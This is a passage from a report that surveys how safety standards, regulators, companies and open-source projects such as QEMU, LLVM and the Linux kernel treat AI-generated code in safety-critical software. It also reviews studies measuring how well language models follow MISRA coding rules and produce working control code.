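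The standard has also taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The working group then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

### An FAA notice that required human review

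A former FAA rule, Notice N 1370.51, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), required human review of all output that generative AI created "within the FAA" for "validity, accuracy and completeness". It took effect on 3 October 2024 and would have covered the output of AI coding tools.

But the notice applied only to the FAA's own employees and contractors. It came from the agency's information technology office and covered topics such as approved software, confidential data and copyright. Applying to the FAA for approval doesn't make an aircraft manufacturer a contractor, so the notice didn't affect how manufacturers' programmers wrote flight control software.

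It could still have affected some safety-critical software, because the FAA runs air traffic control in the United States and pays contractors to develop software for it. A contractor who used an AI tool for that work would have had to discuss it with the FAA's contracting staff and use only approved tools. It is less clear whether code that a company generated on its own premises counted as output "within the FAA."

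The notice also barred FAA employees from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. An engineer could perhaps have used an approved tool to search an applicant's documents, but could not have cited the tool's answer as the reason for approving an aircraft.

For code, the notice was stricter than DO-178C in requiring a person to review all AI output, since DO-178C allows Level D source code to go unread. It was weaker in that it didn't require the reviewer to be independent, the code to be traced to requirements or test coverage to be measured. It also applied the same instruction to a memo as to a radar program.

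The notice was an interim policy set to expire on 3 October 2025, and the FAA planned to replace it with a more comprehensive policy on generative AI. Meanwhile, President Trump had revoked the executive order that the notice relied on for its definition of generative AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write their own generative AI policies within 270 days. It is unclear what, if anything, replaced the FAA's review requirement.

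### Space

NASA's software handbook contains the recommendation that comes closest to limiting AI coding tools. Topic 8.25, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, recommends that projects limit AI to "non-safety-critical applications" unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. The safety case sets out the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. The recommendation is meant to apply until the agency's policy changes.

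Read literally, the topic's definitions could include a coding agent. They define an AI system as any software that uses data-driven models to produce predictions, recommendations, "generations" or actions, and the topic's scope explicitly covers large language models and agents that use tools. The topic also links to SWE-146, NASA's requirement on automatically generated source code. If coding agents are included, a project would need an approved safety case before an agent could write code for a spacecraft's abort system.

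Most of the topic makes sense only for AI in the product, however. It recommends that projects monitor the AI in operation, watch for changes in its input data, add circuit breakers that stop it when it behaves unsafely, and define when it has to pass a decision to a person. These measures would not make a C function that an agent wrote two years before launch any safer. One passage says a project can use "AI as safety critical code" if it develops and vets a plan for training and testing the AI. That clearly describes a trained model on board.

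The handbook's structure also favours this narrower reading. NASA covers AI and software engineering in topic 7.25 and auto-generated code in a separate topic, 8.11. An earlier edition put auto-generated code in the same topic as model-based development, which reflects the conventional generators engineers used then.

Even on the wider reading, topic 8.25 would not be a ban. NASA describes the handbook as practical guidance for meeting its requirements, and the topic uses "recommended" and "should". The binding rule on generated code is still SWE-146. Even so, a NASA project that wants to use an AI coding tool for safety-critical software would be wise to agree in advance with its assurance authority on how to apply the topic.

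NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, an article from February 2026, suggests using AI tools to check requirements, find defects and review code without running it. Under Topic 8.25, assurance staff must validate how the tools are used and what they report.

European space projects follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its product assurance standard, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, covers automatic code generation without singling out AI. Tests of generated code must achieve the same objectives as tests of handwritten code. If a supplier skips some verification or testing because it relies on the generator, the generator needs at least as much verification and validation as the code would. This resembles the approach in aviation, and a language model would face similar obstacles. ECSS also published a handbook on machine learning in 2024, but it covers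 trained models in space systems rather than AI-generated code.

### Cars

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no special rule for AI coding tools, so a carmaker must determine an AI tool's tool confidence level as it would for any other tool. The 2018 edition applies until the third edition, which ISO is preparing, replaces it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI that is part of a road vehicle's safety-related systems, such as a pedestrian detector. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, although ELISA lists it under the near future of AI-based tooling, together with ED-324 and the draft ISO 22440 series.

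### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published much more about AI inside medical devices than about AI that writes their software. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers the whole life of devices that contain AI. Another guidance document lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for planned changes to a device's AI model. Neither applies to an infusion pump just because an AI tool wrote part of its ordinary C code.

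The FDA's 2002 general guidance on software validation is more relevant to that code. It recommends checking source code against coding guidelines, often through inspections and walkthroughs, and tracing the code to its specifications and tests. It makes no exception for generated code, but like other FDA guidance it is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

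IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, doesn't mention AI coding tools either. Its category "software of unknown provenance" might seem to fit their output. This category includes generally available software that wasn't developed for the medical device, and previously developed software without adequate records of its development.

Code that an AI tool writes for a particular infusion pump doesn't fit the first description, because the manufacturer had it written for that device. An AI-written function reused from an old project could fit the second if nobody kept a record of how it was produced. The manufacturer would then have to specify what it needs the function to do and, for the more dangerous classes of software, consider how the function could contribute to a hazard. Treating new AI-written code this way would be a poor shortcut, because the category exists for software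 whose history the manufacturer can't control. With new code, the manufacturer can keep the requirements, review the code and record the tests from the start.

### Nuclear power

IEC 60880, the 2006 standard for software that performs a nuclear plant's most important safety functions, has no specific rule on AI coding tools, but it does have requirements for software tools in general. The evidence required for a tool depends on factors such as whether the tool could introduce a fault and whether engineers would find the fault by other means.

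In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed IEEE 7-4.3.2, a standard for digital safety systems. Under its 2003 edition, developers can justify a software tool either by validating it or by using it so that verification will find the defects it misses. Developers using an AI tool to draft code for a reactor's shutdown system would have to justify it in one of these ways.

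In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI systems in nuclear applications. The principles are advice on introducing AI safely and don't ban AI-generated code.

### Defence

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, bases the amount of checking on the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. It has no special rule for AI-written code. For software in the most critical of its five categories, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. In the next category, the required analysis stops at the design, so whether anyone has to examine the code depends on the danger, as it does under DO-178C.

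*Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies report on US military software, says that most software engineering tasks will likely involve extensive use of AI. It also warns that AI tools carry some risk and that the best ways to reduce it are still unknown. The report advises the government and places no obligations on contractors.

In Britain, Defence Standard 00-055 requires contractors to justify the safety of software and other programmable parts of military systems, but it is not known to ban AI-written code. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, mainly concerns AI that the armed forces develop, buy or use. As with NASA's topic 8.25, a contractor might have to ask whether the directive covers a coding agent.

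### How the rules compare

"No special rule" in the table means that the ordinary requirements apply to AI-written code. None of the entries forbids it.

| Rule | Kind | Main restriction or requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716, Table A.3 | Limits AI in the product | AI not recommended at SIL 1 to 4 | In force as a standard |
| EN 50716, draft amendment A1 | No special rule | Adds guidance on AI tools, but no requirements | Draft |
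| IEC 61508-3, AI fault correction | Limits AI in the product | Not recommended at SIL 2 to 4 | New edition in preparation |
| DO-178C, with FAA and EASA guidance | No special rule | Applicant meets the objectives for the software's level | Accepted method |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Limits AI in the product | Conditions for Level 1 and 2 AI | Proposal |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Limits AI in the product | Adds guidance on Level 3 AI and further techniques | Draft guidance |
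| ED-324/ARP6983 | Limits AI in the product | Frozen models only, up to Level C | Draft |
| FAA Notice N 1370.51 | Requires human review | FAA staff and contractors review all generative AI output | Due to lapse in October 2025 |
| NASA handbook topic 8.25 | Limits AI in the product, on the likelier reading | Safety case for AI in safety-critical uses | Recommendation |
| ECSS-Q-ST-80C | No special rule | Same test objectives for generated and hand-written code | Applies through contracts |
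| ISO 26262:2018 | No special rule | Carmaker determines the tool's confidence level | New edition in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Limits AI in the product | Conditions for AI in vehicles | Voluntary specification |
| FDA software validation guidance and IEC 62304 | No special rule | Ordinary software verification | Guidance and standard |
| IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 | No special rule | Evidence for the tool, or checks that catch its errors | Standards |
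| MIL-STD-882E and Defence Standard 00-055 | No special rule | Ordinary safety analysis and testing | Apply through contracts |

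## Companies and open-source projects that ban AI-generated code

Most outright bans on AI-generated code come from employers and open-source projects, not from standards or regulators. An employer can forbid its programmers to use AI tools, and a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can refuse code that a model wrote.

### Company bans

Black Duck (2025), which sells code-checking tools, hired the survey firm Censuswide to question 785 development and security professionals about embedded software, the software built into machines and devices. About 89% of their organisations used AI coding assistants. A quarter prohibited them, but Black Duck reports that 75% of those organisations admitted that developers used them anyway. In an interview on the same page, the survey's principal researcher puts the share at about 70%. Both figures are consistent with another result,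 that 18% of all the organisations knew of developers using AI against company policy. On these numbers, about 7% of organisations had a ban that, as far as the respondent knew, developers obeyed.

The survey is good evidence that people often break such bans, but it doesn't show how much code they generate with AI. Black Duck's public summaries don't give the wording of the questions, and respondents can only report what they know about their colleagues. A developer who once asked a chatbot to explain an error message might count the same as a team that generates most of its code. Not all embedded software is safety-critical, and Black Duck found Python overtaking C++ in some contexts, which suggests that many respondents work on less critical products. Black Duck also has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code gets past company rules.

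Black Duck's newer survey, *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*, polled 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026. It found that 97% used AI coding assistants and only 1% said their organisation didn't allow them. The 1% leaves out anyone who used the tools despite a ban, so bans may be more common than that figure suggests. The comparable figure from 2025 is therefore the 7%, not the 25%. The newer survey also covered software of all kinds, so it can't show whether makers of embedded systems have lifted their bans.

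### Projects that refuse AI-generated code

Cloud Hypervisor runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. Techzine's *Cloud Hypervisor prohibits AI-generated code in new release* reports that the project banned AI-generated code with version 48. The project declines any contribution known to contain or derive from a language model's output. According to TechRadar's *Cloud Hypervisor says no to AI code*, the maintainers want to avoid licensing problems and limit the work of reviewing and maintaining code. They may revisit the policy as the models "evolve and mature".

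QEMU, which can imitate one kind of computer on another, adopted a ban similar to Cloud Hypervisor's in 2025, but QEMU's also covers contributions that maintainers only suspect of containing AI-generated code. QEMU's *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* bases the ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin, which contributors must sign to state that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. QEMU's developers didn't think anyone could credibly sign it for AI output, because there is no consensus on how that output is licensed. They planned to "start strict and safe, then relax". The patch *docs: hacking: Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* proposed a ban in the same words for libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines.

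QEMU's developers have since discussed relaxing the ban. Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, proposed an exception for changes with "limited creative content", such as repeating the same mechanical edit across many files. A broader proposal followed in May 2026. The forum user grahamperrin quotes its explanation that a total ban had become harder to justify as the tools improved. *QEMU may allow AI-generated contributions in non-critical areas* (2026) reports that the proposal would allow AI-generated tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. AI-generated changes to core code would remain banned unless a maintainer agreed in advance.

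The proposal's boundary depends on how easily the project could remove code after a copyright complaint, not on how much harm an error could do. That would be the wrong criterion for safety-critical software, because a small change with almost no creative content can still be dangerous. The extra condition that let the thrust reverser deploy after a sensor failure was such a change.

### Projects that accept it on conditions

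LLVM is a set of components used to build many compilers, so an error in it could put wrong instructions into many products. Its policy requires "a human in the loop". Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model generates before they ask others to review it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable for the change, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand.

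The policy bans agents from acting in the project's online spaces without human approval. It also bans everyone from using AI to fix the easy problems set aside for beginners, because beginners are supposed to learn by fixing them.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also accepts AI-generated code. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits the code responsible for reviewing all of it, complying with the licence and signing the Developer Certificate of Origin, which an AI agent may not sign. When an AI assistant finds and fixes a bug, it must normally try to reproduce the bug first and state anything it couldn't build or test. It must never send the result to the maintainers itself.

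Avocado, a framework for automated testing, has the most explicit rule on understanding AI-generated code. Its *Policy for AI-Generated Code* says contributors "must fully understand" any AI-generated code they submit, and tells them not to submit code they can't debug themselves.

| Project | AI-generated code | What the contributor must do | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | Refused from version 48 | Leave it out | None, because of the ban |
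| QEMU | Refused under the 2025 policy; exceptions proposed in 2026 | Leave it out | Proposed for the exceptions |
| LLVM | Accepted | Read and review it, and be able to answer questions | Required if the amount is substantial |
| Linux kernel | Accepted | Review it, sign for it and take full responsibility | Formal tag dropped in autumn 2026 |
| Avocado | Accepted | Review and fully understand it | Tool and percentage generated |

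LLVM and Linux, the projects with the closest links to safety-critical products, do not ban AI-generated code. Manufacturers compile product code with LLVM-based compilers, and ELISA exists because companies want to run Linux inside safety-critical systems. Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU do ban it, but Cloud Hypervisor is designed for data centres, and engineers mostly use QEMU to develop and test software. ELISA's June 2026 workshop slides still marked its discussion of AI-based tools as work in progress.

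A manufacturer can't rely on any project's AI policy as evidence of safety. A carmaker that builds on Linux must justify its use of the kernel to its own assessor, and a volunteer reviewer's signature on a patch doesn't meet any objective of a safety standard. But the policy affects how hard the kernel is to justify. If contributors understand what they submit, the carmaker's engineers have someone to ask and a better chance of finding a written explanation.

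### The grounds for a ban

Four concerns come up in these policies and the arguments about them, and some have more to do with safety than others.

| Concern | Does it affect safety? | Would it remain if models made no errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear copyright | Hardly | Yes |
| Security flaws | Yes, if an attacker could make the product dangerous | No |
| Load on reviewers | Indirectly, because tired reviewers miss errors | Partly |
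| Code that nobody can explain | Yes | Yes |

AI-generated code raises two copyright concerns. One is that a model may reproduce someone else's code, which the project would have no right to distribute. LLVM's policy warns that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright. The other is that nobody may own the copyright in AI output. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critic's blog post, argues that purely AI-generated material has no copyright protection in the United States, so unmarked AI code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable. That goes too far, since people would still hold copyright in the parts they wrote, though it might become harder to prove which parts those are. Neither problem causes a safety failure. At most, a manufacturer might have to replace code in an approved product and verify the replacement.

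LLVM adopted a policy mainly because of the load on reviewers. Its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* describes a growing volume of "nuisance contributions" made with language models during 2025. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes the project more effort than the change is worth. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer who gave up the role because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Even if models made no mistakes, reviewers would still have to decide whether the project wanted each change.

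Code that nobody can explain is the concern most closely related to safety, and better models would not remove it. Even a model that never made a programming error would create derived requirements wherever its instructions were incomplete, and someone would have to notice them. Engineers might also need to change the function years later, and they would have to know what it was for. This is a reason to require contributors to understand the code they submit, as LLVM and Avocado do, but it supports a ban only if contributors can't be trusted to do so.

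A company may also ban online AI tools because it fears that programmers will send its confidential source code to an outside supplier. A model that runs on the company's own computers avoids this problem.

### Whether anyone can detect AI-written code

The main objection to a ban is that nobody can reliably enforce it. In July 2026, a kernel developer pointed out in the thread *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that people can deny having used a model even when a patch shows obvious signs of it, because there is "no definite proof".

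Code contains little evidence that a detector can use to tell whether AI wrote it. Many functions are short, coding standards make everyone's code look alike, and a programmer can rename variables or rewrite a few lines. Often the code is neither clearly human-written nor clearly AI-generated, as when a person writes half a function and accepts a model's suggestion for the rest.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many changes that people wrote themselves. If 500 of a project's 5,000 changes are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 450 AI-written changes and 225 human-written ones. A third of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss 50 AI-written changes. QEMU's rule against suspected AI code carries the same risk of false accusations whenever a maintainer judges by style.

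A ban that nobody can enforce may lead developers to hide their use of AI from reviewers they would otherwise have told. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* concludes from Black Duck's survey that "Policy is not a control" and argues that companies must be able to trace AI-written code when it arrives. Jama Software sells traceability tools, but the argument doesn't depend on whose tools a company uses.

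### What happened to the kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel project has tried disclosure, which also depends on honesty. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written policy at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. The resulting policy appeared with Linux 7.0 and asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version.

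In July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the names gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little information. Layton proposed removing the tag; he argued that not everyone used it and nobody had made clear what the information was for. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected in the thread *Re: Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the tag was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintains.

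By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, through its seventh release candidate, carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it. The requirement was gone from the kernel's documentation by early November. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, also rejected bans on AI tools, saying that what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing.

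The kernel's experience weakens the case for disclosure, but disclosure still isn't equivalent to a ban. The tag marked about 1,850 changes as AI-assisted. A ban would have kept those changes out or led contributors to hide their use of AI. However, a missing tag didn't show that a change was free of AI. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but according to a report quoted in LPAR, this information should now go in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent description of the change.

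LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. This is a strong objection for safety-critical software. If engineers discover that one version of a model tends to misread the end points of a range, a company that recorded which functions that version wrote can recheck only those functions instead of everything. The records must name the model version for this to work, so the kernel project had already given up most of this benefit in July, before it dropped the tag.

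An employer can keep better records of AI-generated code than a volunteer project can because it controls its programmers' computers. It can have the approved tool automatically label the code it generates. In Black Duck's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents reported automatic labelling, while 38% relied on developers to add comments by hand. A developer can still copy code from an unapproved tool, but has less reason to if an approved one is available.

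### What a ban still does

Defenders of bans can reply that most workplace rules have an effect even though they are hard to enforce. A ban makes clear who is at fault if AI-written code causes harm, and it deters some people even if others ignore it. In the July thread on the kernel's tag, another developer answered the point about enforcement by noting that kernel development depends on trust. Contributors who hide what they were told to disclose can expect maintainers to trust them less and demand more of their later patches, and this penalty can also help enforce a ban.

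This reply is right about responsibility, but a project can assign responsibility without a ban. LLVM and the Linux kernel hold contributors fully responsible for the code they submit, whatever its source. Knowing who is responsible for a function also doesn't help a safety assessor decide whether it is faulty.

Hidden AI use does less damage where people verify all the code, because a reviewer who checks it against the requirements can catch an AI tool's mistake without knowing where it came from. The greater danger is that a programmer and a tester both secretly rely on the same model, so the tests are not independent of the code. A disclosure rule that covers tests and reviews as well as code gives the company a chance to notice this.

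## How well AI models write code to safety rules

Software can check many of the rules in MISRA C and MISRA C++, so researchers often use them to measure how well AI models write safety-related code. Other researchers have tested whether the code works, mostly in simulations.

### What the MISRA rules forbid

MISRA began as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association and published its first rules for C in 1998. Makers of aircraft, trains and medical devices now use them too.

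C needs such rules because its standard does not fully define how programs behave. In the slides *MISRA*, Banks (2025), chairman of the MISRA C working group, counts 211 cases, including integer overflow, in which the international standard imposes no requirements on what the program does. In another 61 cases, the compiler may choose between several possibilities, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A program that works with one compiler may therefore fail with another. MISRA C defines a subset of the language that leaves fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

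MISRA C:2025 has 201 rules and 22 directives. The directives cover wider matters, such as traceability to requirements. Across both groups, 22 guidelines are mandatory, and a project may never break them. It may break the 153 required guidelines only with a documented justification, and it should normally follow the 47 advisory ones.

Rule 5-0-10 of MISRA C++:2008 shows what the rules are for. Suppose `flags` is an eight-bit number, 00001111, and a programmer wants to flip every bit and then move the result four places to the right:

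`uint8_t result = (~flags) >> 4U;`

Flipping the bits should give 11110000, and moving them should give 00001111, or 15. But C++ first widens `flags` to a larger integer, usually of 32 bits, so the flip also turns 24 extra zeros into ones. The move brings four of those ones into the lowest eight bits, and the result is 11111111, or 255. Under the rule, the programmer must convert the flipped value back to eight bits immediately:

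`uint8_t result = static_cast<uint8_t>(~flags) >> 4U;`

This line gives 15. Both versions compile.

### What a checking tool can decide

MISRA labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. If a rule is decidable, a tool can in principle determine whether any program follows it. The advisory rule that a function should have a single exit is decidable, because a tool only has to look for extra `return` statements.

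The rule against pointer arithmetic that produces an invalid memory address is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the code complies. Compliance can depend on values that exist only while the program runs. A checking tool must therefore miss some violations or raise some false alarms. Directives can be even harder to check, because doing so may require design documents as well as code.

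Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement*, a list from a maker of checking tools, classes 21 of that edition's 221 guidelines as "not statically enforceable" and 193 of the other 200 as enforced. The 193 include Rule 1.3, which bans all undefined behaviour. That rule is undecidable, so "enforced" can only mean that the tool checks for violations, not that it finds them all. So when a study reports no violations in a model's code, it means that a particular tool found none.

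### MISRA's position on AI-generated code

MISRA has no known published statement on code written by language models. Its introduction to automatic code generation, MISRA (2025), covers only tools that translate a model drawn in a language such as Simulink into source code. It notes that these tools can produce code with undesirable features, so similar criteria can apply to generated and handwritten code.

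MISRA relaxes some guidelines for generated code. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* quotes a manager at the toolmaker Perforce describing such code as "never read or modified by a human". A rule against names in which the letter O could be mistaken for a zero has little purpose if nobody reads the names.

A company that left AI-written code unread would have a weak case for claiming the same relaxations. With a conventional generator, people check the model that the code is generated from, and MISRA has separate guidelines for drawing that model. ISO 26262 also requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same test cases on the model and on the generated code and compare the results. A request in English can't be run, so engineers would have no results to compare with the code's.

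Parasoft, a toolmaker with a representative in the MISRA C working group, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standards as human-written code, because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based code generators. This account is second-hand but fits MISRA's definition of automatic code generation.

### Counting rule violations

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, which show whether data has changed in transit. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++, but none of the programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, fully complied. A checking tool found 13 violations in DeepSeek-V3's program, 18 in GPT-4o's, 25 in Microsoft Copilot's, 32 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 67 in Meta AI's.

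The ranking means little, partly because each chatbot wrote only one program and a second request might have changed the order. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. Sixteen of GPT-4o's 18 violations were in two lines that only tested the checksum functions. In the functions themselves, GPT-4o broke only one required rule, 5-0-10, by shifting a number without converting the result back to its original type. The number was small enough that the answer was still right, and GPT-4o corrected the line when Umer asked.

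A larger experiment, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, used 26 C++ tasks and four models, with 20 runs in each condition. Without help, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines, mostly of an advisory rule that discourages the standard names for integer types. Adding short instructions on the three, five or ten rules that each model broke most often cut violations by 44% to 83%, and GPT-5 and o3 reached about four per thousand lines. In two cases, however, significantly fewer programs passed their tests after the model received the instructions.

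*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a report from Middle East Technical University, covered both compliance and correctness. In December 2025, Öztop gave six AI tools two tasks in C, three times each, and asked for full MISRA C compliance. The first task was a checksum called CRC16. The second was COBS, an encoding that removes zero bytes from data so that a zero can mark the end of a message, which requires much more careful handling of memory than CRC16.

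| Tool | Violations per CRC16 program | Violations per COBS program | COBS programs that worked first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

None of the 36 programs broke a mandatory rule. About half of the COBS violations were functions with more than one exit, which break only an advisory rule. Öztop suggests that Claude may have put following the rules ahead of getting the logic right, but three programs per tool are too few to establish that.

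More worryingly, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot each wrote a decoder when asked only for an encoder. The most serious violations, three cases of pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address, were all in decoders. Under DO-178C, an unrequested decoder would be extraneous code.

### Comparisons with production code

Zinovyeva and colleagues compared AI-written code with code by AUMOVIO's engineers for 822 functions from production software. They gave the models each function's signature, documentation, requirements and surrounding interfaces, then counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, a set of standards for car software.

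In C, the engineers' code averaged 2.45 coding-rule violations per function, while the models' averages ranged from 1.22 to 1.80. In C++, the engineers' code had fewer violations than the models', averaging 0.84 per function against 1.25 to 2.88.

The C result doesn't show that the models wrote safer code. The checkers looked for patterns in the text, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the function uses it, and the models added such tests almost everywhere. Engineers often omit the test because another part of the program has already done it, which a pattern checker can't detect. Redundant tests also take up memory, make it harder to calculate the longest time a function could take, and can leave gaps in structural coverage.

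The researchers didn't compile or test any of the generated functions. Of the nine developers in their pilot, one said the assistant's code always followed the rules and five said it did most of the time. The researchers also didn't record whether the developers kept the generated code or how much they edited it, so the study doesn't show whether any of it reached a vehicle.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) applied stricter checks to two control modules for Scania trucks. One blocks the gearbox valves of an electric truck when the engine might run too fast. The other warns the driver when the power steering fluid is low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o wrote their own versions of these modules from the written requirements.

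Claude's gearbox module compiled, the MISRA checker found no violations in it, and a proof tool showed that it met a formal specification. Scania's own module also passed the proof but had six violations of required MISRA rules. The researchers think the violations occurred because Scania uses an adapted version of the rules, not because the code is unsafe.

The proof tool stopped without a proof after ten minutes on each of the AI-written steering fluid modules, although it had proved Scania's version in about eight seconds of processor time. A failed proof doesn't show that the code is wrong, since the tool may have needed more help. The models also had a harder task than the researchers, who had filled gaps in the poor written requirements by studying Scania's code. The models were not given that code. The experiment was preliminary and the researchers published only a selection of the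 runs, so its results can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Whether the code works

Models that lack information about a project may invent it. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for a Python program that uses a public catalogue of vehicle signals to turn off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. Given a one-line request, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all used signals that don't exist, and repeated feedback with error messages didn't lead to a working program.

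When the researchers supplied a list of 20 real signals, the models stopped inventing signals but chose the wrong one of two with similar names. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 succeeded only after they also received a partly written program and one or two corrections. Codex never succeeded, and some of its attempts left the wipers on. The seven smaller models, which ran locally, produced nothing sensible.

Current coding agents can usually search a project for the right signals, so they are less likely to invent signals. They could still confuse two real signals, an error that is harder to find because the program may run normally.

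Feedback from other software helps even weak models write better code. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave small models 5,000 C programming tasks, then showed them the results of compilation and automated analysis, along with examples of earlier repairs. The share of CodeLlama 7B's programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19%, and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B's compilation failures fell from 42% to 22%. The remaining defects show the limits of this approach with those models, but are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

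*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) used a similar loop to develop adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own computer, wrote the function in C++. If a version failed to compile, broke a coding rule or failed a unit test, the model tried again. The feedback left out exactly why a unit test had failed, so that the model couldn't just fit the code to the tests. Across three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass every check. Unit tests accounted for about half of those attempts.

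The researchers then ran the three finished functions in a driving simulator, behind a car whose behaviour varied at random. All three kept a distance of about 10 metres and braked no harder than the requirements allowed. But the researchers chose the 10-metre target themselves, and the formula they quote from the international standard for such systems sets a minimum distance that grows with speed. If the minimum gap were one second, 10 metres would be enough only up to 36 km/h, and a car travelling at 100 km/h would need almost 28 metres. The simulation therefore shows that the code did what the researchers asked, but not that the distance was safe at every speed.

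*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on control software. The study gave seven models five tasks, such as controlling the pump on a tank or the pressure in a vessel with a door. Working as agents, the models wrote firmware, the software built into a device, for a simulated microcontroller connected to a simulation of the equipment. They could build and test their code as often as they liked within an hour, and in the main setting they then submitted it once for hidden tests.

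The tasks included typical safety functions. The pump had to switch off if the sensor sent an invalid reading or nothing for more than a second. The pressure controller had to open its vent whenever the door opened, and could never run the compressor while the vent was open. In the hardest task, an agent had to control the steps of filtering, settling and draining a tank, and start again if something disturbed the process.

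GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs in the main setting, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed eight. Qwen3.5-27B, which a company can run on a single graphics card without sending its code to a supplier, passed nine. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, passed none. With only 15 runs per model, these pass rates are imprecise, and GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

### How old the results are

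None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the approximate age of the newest models each study tested.

| What the models wrote | Newest models tested | Age in December 2026 | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 small C programs | CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 3 years | Compilation, security defects |
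| Checksums in C++ | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 years | Rule violations, compilation |
| Adaptive cruise control | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2 years | Attempts needed, simulated driving |
| Wiper control | GPT-4.1 | 1½ years | Errors, whether the program worked |
| AUMOVIO functions | Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-32B | 1½ years | Violations of pattern-based rules |
| 26 C++ tasks | GPT-5 | Over 1 year | Rule violations, tests passed |
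| CRC16 and COBS in C | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 1 year | Rule violations, tests passed |
| Scania truck modules | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1 year | Rule violations, formal proof |
| Simulated controllers | GPT-5.4 | Under 1 year | Hidden tests in simulation |

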